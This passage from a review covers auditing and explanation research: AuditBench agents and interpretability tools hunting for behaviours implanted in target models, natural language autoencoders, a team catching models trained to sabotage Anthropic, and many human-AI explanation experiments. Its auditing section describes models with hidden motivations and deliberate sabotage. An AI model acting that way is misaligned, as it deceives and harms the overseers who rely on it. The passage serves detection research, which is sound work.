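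The auxiliary model also wrote a varied set of scenarios, some of which the agent might never have considered. Both were Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference in capability doesn't explain this. A separate call that only had to invent varied inputs apparently did better than an agent that also had to plan the investigation, choose tools and interpret results. This supports an explanation based on the tool's design, but the extra computation is still part of it.

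Two further configurations would help separate these causes. In the first, a simple program would require the agent to write 100 inputs for the plain tool, without counting them against its allowance. If success rose to the scaffolded level, the number of samples would account for the gain. In the second, the auxiliary model would write 100 ordinary chat questions. AuditBench had no scaffolded version of chat, so we can't tell from its results whether prefilling and the other sampling methods were needed or any large and varied set of questions would have worked.

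Differences in what input the tools accepted also complicate the comparison between white-box and black-box tools. The tools for SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles accepted no input from the agent. Each returned an analysis of the same 50 prompts, so an agent that suspected the target was hostile to regulation couldn't check which features were active while the target discussed a new law. Activation oracles can answer many kinds of questions, but this tool always used the same one, five times at each position in the text. The scaffolded tools accepted hints, so the agent could adapt them to its current hypothesis.

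AuditBench compared white-box tools that gave the agent fixed reports with black-box tools that the agent could direct. Steering was an exception among the white-box tools, since the agent could choose what to ask the steered target. The weak results for SAEs and the logit lens come from fixed versions of these tools, and interactive versions might do better.

Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw white-box output too long and noisy for the agent to use, so they had to process it. For SAEs, they began with the 50 most active features at each position in the text. A language model then removed features that concerned only grammar or other low-level details, and discarded positions where the remaining features had no common theme. The researchers chose the filter's cut-off by testing 11 values on 12 of the 56 targets. Stricter filtering removed more noise but also discarded useful evidence.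 A designer faces much the same choice when deciding how many SHAP scores to show a loan officer.

### Stronger investigators and more readable tools

A more capable agent might call the right tools without scaffolding, ignore false leads and come up with better hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may make less difference as agents improve. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then, and much stronger agents are now available.

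Anthropic tested a more capable auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a version of the Marks game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a short passage of text. One copy of the target model writes the passage, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the passage alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, which encourages passages that contain real information about the activation. Anthropic developed the tool partly because trained researchers must carefully interpret the output of SAEs.

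Without access to the target's training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs with this tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Using a stronger agent was evidently not enough to make those other tools effective. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the passages for that response. Many of these passages described the odd behavior as a known bias of reward models.

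The passages are easier to read than SAE labels, but they may also contain different information, so the result doesn't show how much the format mattered. Researchers could test this by having a language model rewrite the SAE features as prose and giving the auditor that instead.

The passages can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning phrases that never appeared in the conversation. An auditor can catch these mistakes by checking the conversation, but can't check a claim about the target's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic's researchers read the passages for general themes and look for confirmation from other methods. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and tested the tool on several auditing tasks. Performance on every task improved early in training, but further training made some of the results worse.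 A developer who judged the tool only by its training score might therefore train it for too long.

A better tool can also help a weak investigator. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an add-on that makes a target model describe the behaviours it has learned. With AuditBench's standard agent, the add-on outperformed all the white-box and black-box tools, probably because its output is a hypothesis that the agent only has to test. The agent can therefore skip forming a hypothesis, the step at which many audits with SAEs failed.

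Readable tools don't help strong agents with every task. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained nothing from SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders when predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

None of these experiments used a stronger investigator to repeat AuditBench's comparison of plain and scaffolded tools, so it is unclear how much of scaffolding's benefit depends on the agent's limitations.

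### Tools for human auditors

Human auditors can use displays that AuditBench's agent did not have. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that sort text into categories. For a feature related to sports statistics, it shows snippets of text that activate the feature, which categories the model confuses in such texts, and how the model's predictions vary with the feature's strength. Users can also type their own text to see whether it activates the feature. Another visual tool, *ConceptViz* (2025), lets users explore the concepts that SAEs find in large language models.

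The text box could help with the problem that the agent couldn't solve in the programming example. A person who saw a feature for programming formats could enter an ordinary exercise and then an impossible one, and compare the responses. They could also use the snippets to check whether a label fits. But browsing features takes time, and vivid snippets could suggest a false lead, as Petri's summaries did.

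The human auditing games don't show whether such displays are worth using, because Marks and colleagues varied what the teams could access, and Taylor and colleagues varied which techniques the investigators could apply. A direct test would give two groups of auditors the same SAE features, in a dashboard for one group and a plain list for the other, and count how many implanted behaviours each group found in a fixed time.

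In practice, people may also work with an agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this was an easier task than AuditBench. The experiment tested the person and the agent only as a team, so it can't show whether the person corrected the agent's false leads or accepted its conclusions.

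## Confounds in controlled experiments, and the pooled results

It is also hard to tell what caused the results of many experiments on explanations. A loan officer who gets an explanation usually gets other things with it, such as the AI's advice, more time on the case, or the impression that the system's output can be justified. Any of these could change the officer's decisions, whatever the explanation contains.

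### No AI-only comparison

In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) tested a system called Prescience. It estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall dangerously low and displays the factors that raise or lower the estimate, such as a high body mass index. Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of operations and estimated the risk themselves, with Prescience for about half the cases and without it for the rest.

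The 2017 preprint by Lundberg and colleagues gives the results as an AUC, the probability that a doctor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Period of the prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

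Doctors with Prescience saw both the risk estimate and the explanation, and no group saw the estimate alone. A doctor who copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the estimate could account for the entire gain. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded doctors to stay close to the estimate, or given them reasons to depart from it when they shouldn't have. A group that saw only the estimate would have helped to show which.

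The gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the researchers calculated the p-value by resampling the cases, not the anaesthesiologists, so it is weak evidence about how much other anaesthesiologists would benefit.

### Learning from one condition to the next

Each anaesthesiologist worked both with and without Prescience, so the study compared people with themselves. This *within-subjects* design removes differences in skill between groups, but people can carry over what they learn from one condition to the other.

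Suppose loan officers judge 20 applications without explanations and then 20 with them, and that practice alone makes them 4 percentage points more accurate in the second half. Those 4 points would look like an effect of the explanations. Having half the officers start with explanations cancels out the practice effect on average. But the officers who start with explanations may learn which features matter and keep using that knowledge after the explanations are removed. The study would then underestimate the benefit of explanations.

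A chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* shows that this kind of carryover can happen. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles with an AI that suggested a move after a mistake, then solved up to five more puzzles alone. One group saw only the suggested move, another also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw an explanation they could learn from, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

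| Explanation during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had practised with useful explanations did about as well without them. If the experiment had used these same people as its comparison group, it would have found almost no benefit from explanations.

### Unequal information and feedback

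Groups can also differ in what the researchers tell them, as in many comparisons of static and interactive explanations. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed research on AI-assisted decisions with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline. She describes studies in which one display contained less information relevant to the decision than another, or only some groups learned after each decision whether they had been right. Feedback can teach people when to distrust an AI, so a group that gets both feedback and explanations might improve because of the feedback.

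Hullman and her co-authors found 35 studies that claimed to show biased decisions, but only six gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. For example, someone asked to predict whether a defendant will reoffend needs to know how common reoffending is and how the study will score each kind of mistake. If the researchers leave this out, participants make their own assumptions, and differences between those assumptions add noise that can hide a real effect of the explanations.

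### The mere presence of an explanation

People sometimes respond to being given a reason without considering whether it is any good. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% agreed if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

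Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people given placebo explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given real explanations and none of the ten given no explanation. Median trust in the algorithm, rated on a five-point scale, was 3 with no explanation, 4 with a placebo and 5 with a real explanation.

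With groups this small, a difference as large as four against none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also contained a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This gave no information about the algorithm, but some participants mentioned the promise when they described their choice.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation.

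A bad explanation can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. To increase trust, a placebo explanation may have to sound relevant, or at least not contradict what people can see for themselves.

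### Placebo groups and accuracy

A placebo can also change how well people perform. In the chess experiment, the placebo group, whose explanations were empty sentences, did significantly better in practice than the group without explanations. In the test, however, the placebo group had the lowest average score, and people who had received useful explanations did significantly better (p = 0.024). With only the practice results, the researchers might have concluded that the placebo explanations helped people play chess.

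Before this analysis, the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Removing poor attempts can bias a comparison if the explanations affected who gave up. But the researchers kept about 56% of attempts in each group, so the exclusions probably don't account for the result.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows how a placebo group can correct the baseline. Its 796 participants each made ten comparisons between two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the features that mattered most for one listing, then chose the model they expected to be more accurate in the real world. The researchers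 tested both models on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate, so it was always the right choice.

Some charts showed SHAP scores, others showed the weights of a simple linear model fitted with ridge or lasso, and the placebo charts showed random numbers. Half of the experiment used "dense" data with 19 numerical features, and the other half used "sparse" data with eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories.

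| Source of the chart | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, SHAP appears to beat guessing by almost 20 percentage points, but it beats the random charts by only 9. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown random charts may have beaten guessing because the screen also showed each model's error on the listing. A person who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right on five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which nearly matches the results for random charts. The researchers had told people not to rely on the error, but did not test whether anyone did.

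Ridge weights on the sparse data did 13.5 points worse than random numbers, so a real explanation can be worse than a placebo. But the ridge and lasso charts described different models from the SHAP charts, so the table can't show which method explains a given model best.

### Satisfaction taken for benefit

Researchers who ask only whether people like an explanation may wrongly conclude that it helps them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) compared ratings with performance in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* They asked 1,058 people to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants first saw a guess from the same model, and some also saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model.

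There were three kinds of map. The real ones came from the model that made the guesses and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. The *spurious* ones came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, and often highlighted the wall behind the person. The random ones highlighted arbitrary spots near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
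|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's guess helped participants, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing a real map. Participants also rated whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable. On average, they gave the real maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. A developer who had tested only the random maps might have thought they scored fairly well.

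The faulty maps also did not significantly reduce trust, measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's, even when the model's guess was bad. The estimates of this effect were imprecise enough that random maps could still have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half away from the model's. Some participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong places but kept following the model because its guesses sounded right.

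### Pooling the experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 papers. To limit confounding from the learning effects described above, Haag included only experiments with a separate comparison group and excluded those in which the same people worked with and without explanations. In every task, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, and the measure was the share of correct decisions.

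AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with the AI's advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, roughly as in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, these would be gains of about five points and one point. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the advice's exact effect, because the two figures come from partly different experiments.

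Haag also rated each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups, and excluding participants after assigning them. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

| Risk of bias | Effect compared with AI advice alone | Effect compared with no support |
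|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.28 | No studies |

In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect differed significantly between the three risk levels (p = 0.02) and was not distinguishable from zero in the low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average is probably smaller than 0.09. In the comparison with no support, however, the better studies found the larger effect, so flawed methods don't always inflate results. Only four studies were in the high-risk group.

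### Why the results differ so much

Results from different experiments would vary even if explanations had the same effect everywhere, because each experiment samples different people. *Heterogeneity* is variation beyond that. To measure it, researchers first calculate

*Q* = Σ *wᵢ*(*gᵢ* − *ḡ*)²

where *gᵢ* is the effect in comparison *i*, *ḡ* is the weighted average effect, and *wᵢ* gives more weight to precise estimates. If the true effect were the same in all *k* comparisons, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. The share of the variation that exceeds this is

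*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

Haag's analysis had 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice, with a *Q* of 133.48. That gives an *I*² of (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or about 50%. For the comparison with no support, *I*² was 86%.

Five unusual estimates caused most of the disagreement between studies comparing explained with unexplained advice. Without them, *I*² fell to 15%, while the average effect barely changed. Haag suggests that these five stood out because the studies took place in different settings.

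The type of explanation didn't account for the variation. Compared with AI advice alone, feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was significantly different from zero, but the differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49). The estimate for counterfactuals was imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so their true effect could be the same as that of feature attributions.

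Haag thinks explanation type is too coarse a category, and uses cognitive fit theory to explain why. A feature attribution might be presented as a bar chart or a paragraph, and might help with one task but hinder another. In one study Haag cites, explanations of a model's medical image classifications were associated with less mental effort and better performance. In another, similar explanations changed how people weighed information about an investment, and sometimes led to worse decisions.

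### What an average near zero permits

Explanations could have an average effect of 0.09 and still help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Haag's figures allow a rough estimate of how often each happens. If the 68 comparisons were equally precise, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around the average. If the true effects also followed a bell curve, explanations would reduce accuracy in about a third of settings and raise it by more than 0.3 standard deviations in about a sixth. Without the five unusual estimates, the spread is half as large, and explanations would reduce accuracy in about one setting in seven.

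A bank therefore can't assume from the small average that its own explanations have almost no effect, or that they have a benefit researchers have missed. A careful test with its own officers is better evidence than the average.

Effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. This happened with the beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations helped only when the AI was right.

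### Combinations of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

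The sign of the second result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than if they had always followed it. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

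Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggest that the field should focus less on this question. That suggestion may be too strong, because the analysis compared explanations across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's comparison is better evidence on explanations because its groups came from the same experiments.

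### The most an explanation could add

An experiment that finds no benefit leaves open whether the explanation was poor or the task gave it nothing to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking this before testing an explanation on real users. The researcher first defines the *decision problem*:

- the *state*, which is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether an applicant will repay;
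- the *actions* available, such as approving or refusing;
- the *utility*, which is the value of each action in each state;
- the information the user has, and how often each combination of information and state occurs.

The researcher then calculates how well an ideal user would do. This user knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With no information about the individual case, the ideal user scores

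*R*₀ = max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*, and E means the expected value. With the features *x* of each case, the ideal user can choose a different action each time and scores

*R*ₓ = E[max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]

The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases.

SHAP scores don't help the ideal user, because they depend only on the application and the model, and the ideal user already uses everything useful in the application. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation calculated from the features and the prediction. Such an explanation can help only people who don't fully use the information they have. *R*ₓ is therefore an upper limit for real users too, unless they know something about the case that isn't in *x*.

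Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants, 80 of whom would repay. Approving someone who repays is worth 1 point, approving someone who defaults is worth 0, and refusing is worth 0.7, because the bank can invest the money safely elsewhere. An ideal user could tell from the applications that 75 applicants are strong, with a 92% chance of repaying, and 25 are weak, with a 44% chance.

Without seeing the applications, the ideal user approves everyone and expects 80 points. With them, they approve the strong applicants for 75 × 0.92 = 69 points and refuse the weak ones for 25 × 0.7 = 17.5, a total of 86.5. Suppose real officers who see the applications and the AI's score correctly refuse 15 of the weak applicants but refuse 5 strong ones too. With an explanation, they refuse 20 of the weak applicants and the same 5 strong ones.

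| Who decides | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Ideal user without the applications | 80.0 |
| Officers with the AI's score | 82.8 |
| Officers with the AI's score and an explanation | 84.1 |
| Ideal user with the applications | 86.5 |

The information in the applications is worth at most 6.5 points. Officers already get 2.8 of these, so an explanation can add at most 3.7. This one adds 1.3, about a third of that. A study that reported only the 1.3 points couldn't show whether a better explanation might do more.

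If refusing were worth only 0.4 points, approving even a weak applicant would be better, because it is worth 0.44. The ideal user would approve everyone with or without the applications, so the information in them would be worth nothing. At best, an experiment on this task could show that explanations stop officers from refusing people they should approve, which the bank could also achieve by telling officers to approve everyone.

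In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends that researchers first check whether information about individual cases is valuable enough in the task, and then whether people's unaided decisions leave room for improvement. Only then should they test the explanation on people and compare its effect with these limits.

### Applying the limit to earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did little better than someone who always gave the same answer, and had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Random highlights raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so most of the gain may have come from something else, such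 as closer reading.

The other study, by Bansal and colleagues, found no overall benefit from explanations of beer and book reviews. The reanalysis found that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the result before the experiment began.

They also tried it on a simple audit, in which a language model, standing in for a human auditor, judged whether a small model had learned from toxic comments. The auditor saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal user would need, but the language model's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, far less than an ideal user could gain. As in AuditBench, the auditor left good evidence unused.

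Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They argue that even an explanation that doesn't allow this can help by drawing attention to something useful in the case. The two views overlap, because an explanation that points an officer to a wrong income figure draws attention to something useful and also helps the officer verify the answer.

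The method requires cases whose true outcome is known. It also requires a utility for every outcome, which a hospital or court may be unable to agree on. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the result for a range of possible utilities. With complex data such as X-rays, every case is unique, so the ideal user would appear to predict each one perfectly. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the limit then depends on how they group them. The limit is also the same for every explanation of a given task, so a high limit doesn't mean that a particular explanation will work.

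## How simplified tasks, users and cases change the result

An experiment with no confounds can still mislead a bank about whether explanations would help its loan officers. The participants may be crowdworkers instead of loan officers, approving a bad loan may cost nobody any money, and the AI may be wrong far more often than the bank's own model. Each of these simplifications can change how much an explanation appears to help.

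### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

Many experiments ask people only to predict the AI's answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this proxy task leads to the same conclusions as the decision task it replaces.

In the first experiment, 183 crowdworkers looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and participants predicted its answer. They knew the true fat content, so they only had to work out how the AI would classify the meal. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

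For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals the AI considered similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. For example, one list contained avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

In the second experiment, 102 other crowdworkers saw the same photographs and decided for themselves whether each meal reached the threshold. Eighteen of them worked without the AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with examples for half of the meals and ingredients for the other half.

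| Result | Predicting the AI, examples | Predicting the AI, ingredients | Own decision, examples | Own decision, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredients. People predicted the AI's answers equally accurately with both kinds of explanation, but those making decisions caught significantly more of its mistakes with examples (p = 0.01), a difference that the proxy task did not reveal. When the AI was right, the two kinds worked about equally well.

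Even on the real task, people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them. They preferred the one with which they followed more of the AI's mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) later found that people who enjoyed a task more relied slightly more on wrong advice and learned slightly less. Both correlations were about 0.1 in size, so enjoyment was almost useless for predicting performance.

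In the second experiment, participants were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with both its answers and explanations. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%. The gain from adding explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

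Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the results differed between the two tasks because the tasks demand different amounts of effort. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, so they prefer the kind that is easier to use. People making their own decisions can accept the AI's answer and skip an explanation that looks demanding. They may also take a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Neither experiment measured how closely people read the explanations, so this account is untested. The tasks also differed in other ways. Only the people predicting the AI knew the true fat content, and they earned $2 instead of $5.

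The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples, much like the people who had predicted the AI's answers. If they had shared the preferences of the crowdworkers who made decisions, a result this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud works like a cognitive forcing function, making people examine explanations they would otherwise skip. Graduate students in a laboratory may differ from crowdworkers in other ways. Many of the 11 participants found mistakes easier to identify with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when it gave examples.

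Designers often test an interface by asking users to think aloud. A loan officer who thinks aloud may look more careful than the same officer working alone.

### Lay participants in place of experts

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the skin-diagnosis research that Zewe described, included both members of the public and doctors. In the first of its two experiments, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images.

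| What lay participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without the AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Written explanations had the largest average benefit for the public but the smallest for doctors, about 8 points less than the AI's prediction alone, though that difference was not statistically significant.

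Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues conclude instead that expertise protected them. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and classified more of them as "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. A student who rejected wrong advice and then made a different mistake would also count as deferential, so the students may have been less skilled rather than more trusting.

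Explanations may sway experts too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation has been found to change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

In at least one case, results from lay participants gave a good estimate of the benefit to experts. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. Everyone saw a quality score from an AI, and one group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards workers approved and the share of defective boards they rejected. It was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap, a gain of 7.7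 percentage points. Among crowdworkers who did the same task, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

These gains are far larger than the average in Haag's meta-analysis. They fit Fok and Weld's argument, since a worker can look at the highlighted spot and check whether a component is missing. Crowdworkers may have gained nearly as much for the same reason. Diagnosing a rare skin disease, by contrast, takes knowledge that a heatmap doesn't provide.

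Experts may also need different explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies and found too little testing with the intended users. They report that experts care more about how the model works overall and rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. They recommend that researchers report how much participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI, so readers can judge who the results apply to.

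"Expert" can also be too broad a category. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marking the relevant area of an X-ray improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.042). The gain for radiologists was 3.4% and not significant (p = 0.12). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the groups, so these results alone don't show that radiologists benefit less.

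### Low stakes and no time pressure

Low-stakes experiments may exaggerate overreliance. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people overrelied on the AI less when correct answers earned more money. But higher stakes don't guarantee careful thought. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid effortful reasoning even when making medical diagnoses.

Experts may bring habits from their jobs into an experiment where nothing is at stake. Senoner and colleagues also asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, for a payment that did not depend on performance. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI, but they also raised many false alarms. The researchers think the radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion is more serious than ordering an unnecessary scan. Heatmaps reduced the false alarms but did not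 change the share of lesions found. Crowdworkers without this habit of caution might have used the heatmaps differently.

Accountability can also change what people want from an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team that built an AI to predict a medical risk. The developers had assumed that clinicians wanted technical information about how the model worked, but one clinician, who would be accountable for the final decision, wanted to compare what the AI had detected with her own observations. A crowdworker who is accountable to nobody has less reason to want that comparison.

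Participants in experiments can also usually take as long as they like. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), researchers showed clinicians charts produced with LIME. The clinicians found explanations of single cases helpful, especially when these agreed with their own knowledge. But they warned that the charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, particularly when several features together pointed to a diagnosis. The researchers had taught participants how to read the charts before the pilot study, and a busy clinic might not have time for that training.

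A simple display can help people who are working quickly. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for 200 images, or about ten seconds each, and typically took about five seconds with or without the heatmap. The researchers excluded six of the original 56 workers from the main analysis because they ran out of time, but including them did not change the conclusion. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap would have helped more or less without a limit.

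### Short studies without feedback

The food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues lasted seven to ten minutes, while a loan officer may use the same system for years. With more experience, people might learn which cases the AI tends to get wrong and use its explanations to recognise them. If so, a short study would underestimate how much the explanations help.

A short study could overestimate the benefit of explanations, because people may stop reading them once the novelty wears off. Bahel and colleagues found that students were already spending much less time on explanations by the fourth hint.

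People learn about an AI's weaknesses faster when they find out whether each decision was right. A factory may discover a faulty circuit board within days, but a borrower might take years to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An experiment would therefore be unrealistic if it revealed the answer after every loan decision, or never revealed it for circuit boards.

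Short studies also make it hard to see how individuals respond. Each participant in the skin experiments judged only 12 images, and members of the public saw two wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these may be too few to identify individual patterns. Someone who followed both wrong predictions might trust the AI blindly or might have happened to get two difficult cases.

Before anyone designs an explanation, longer studies can reveal what people want to know. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* deliberately gave clinicians an early version with no explanations, so that their questions would show what was missing.

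### An unrealistic share of AI errors

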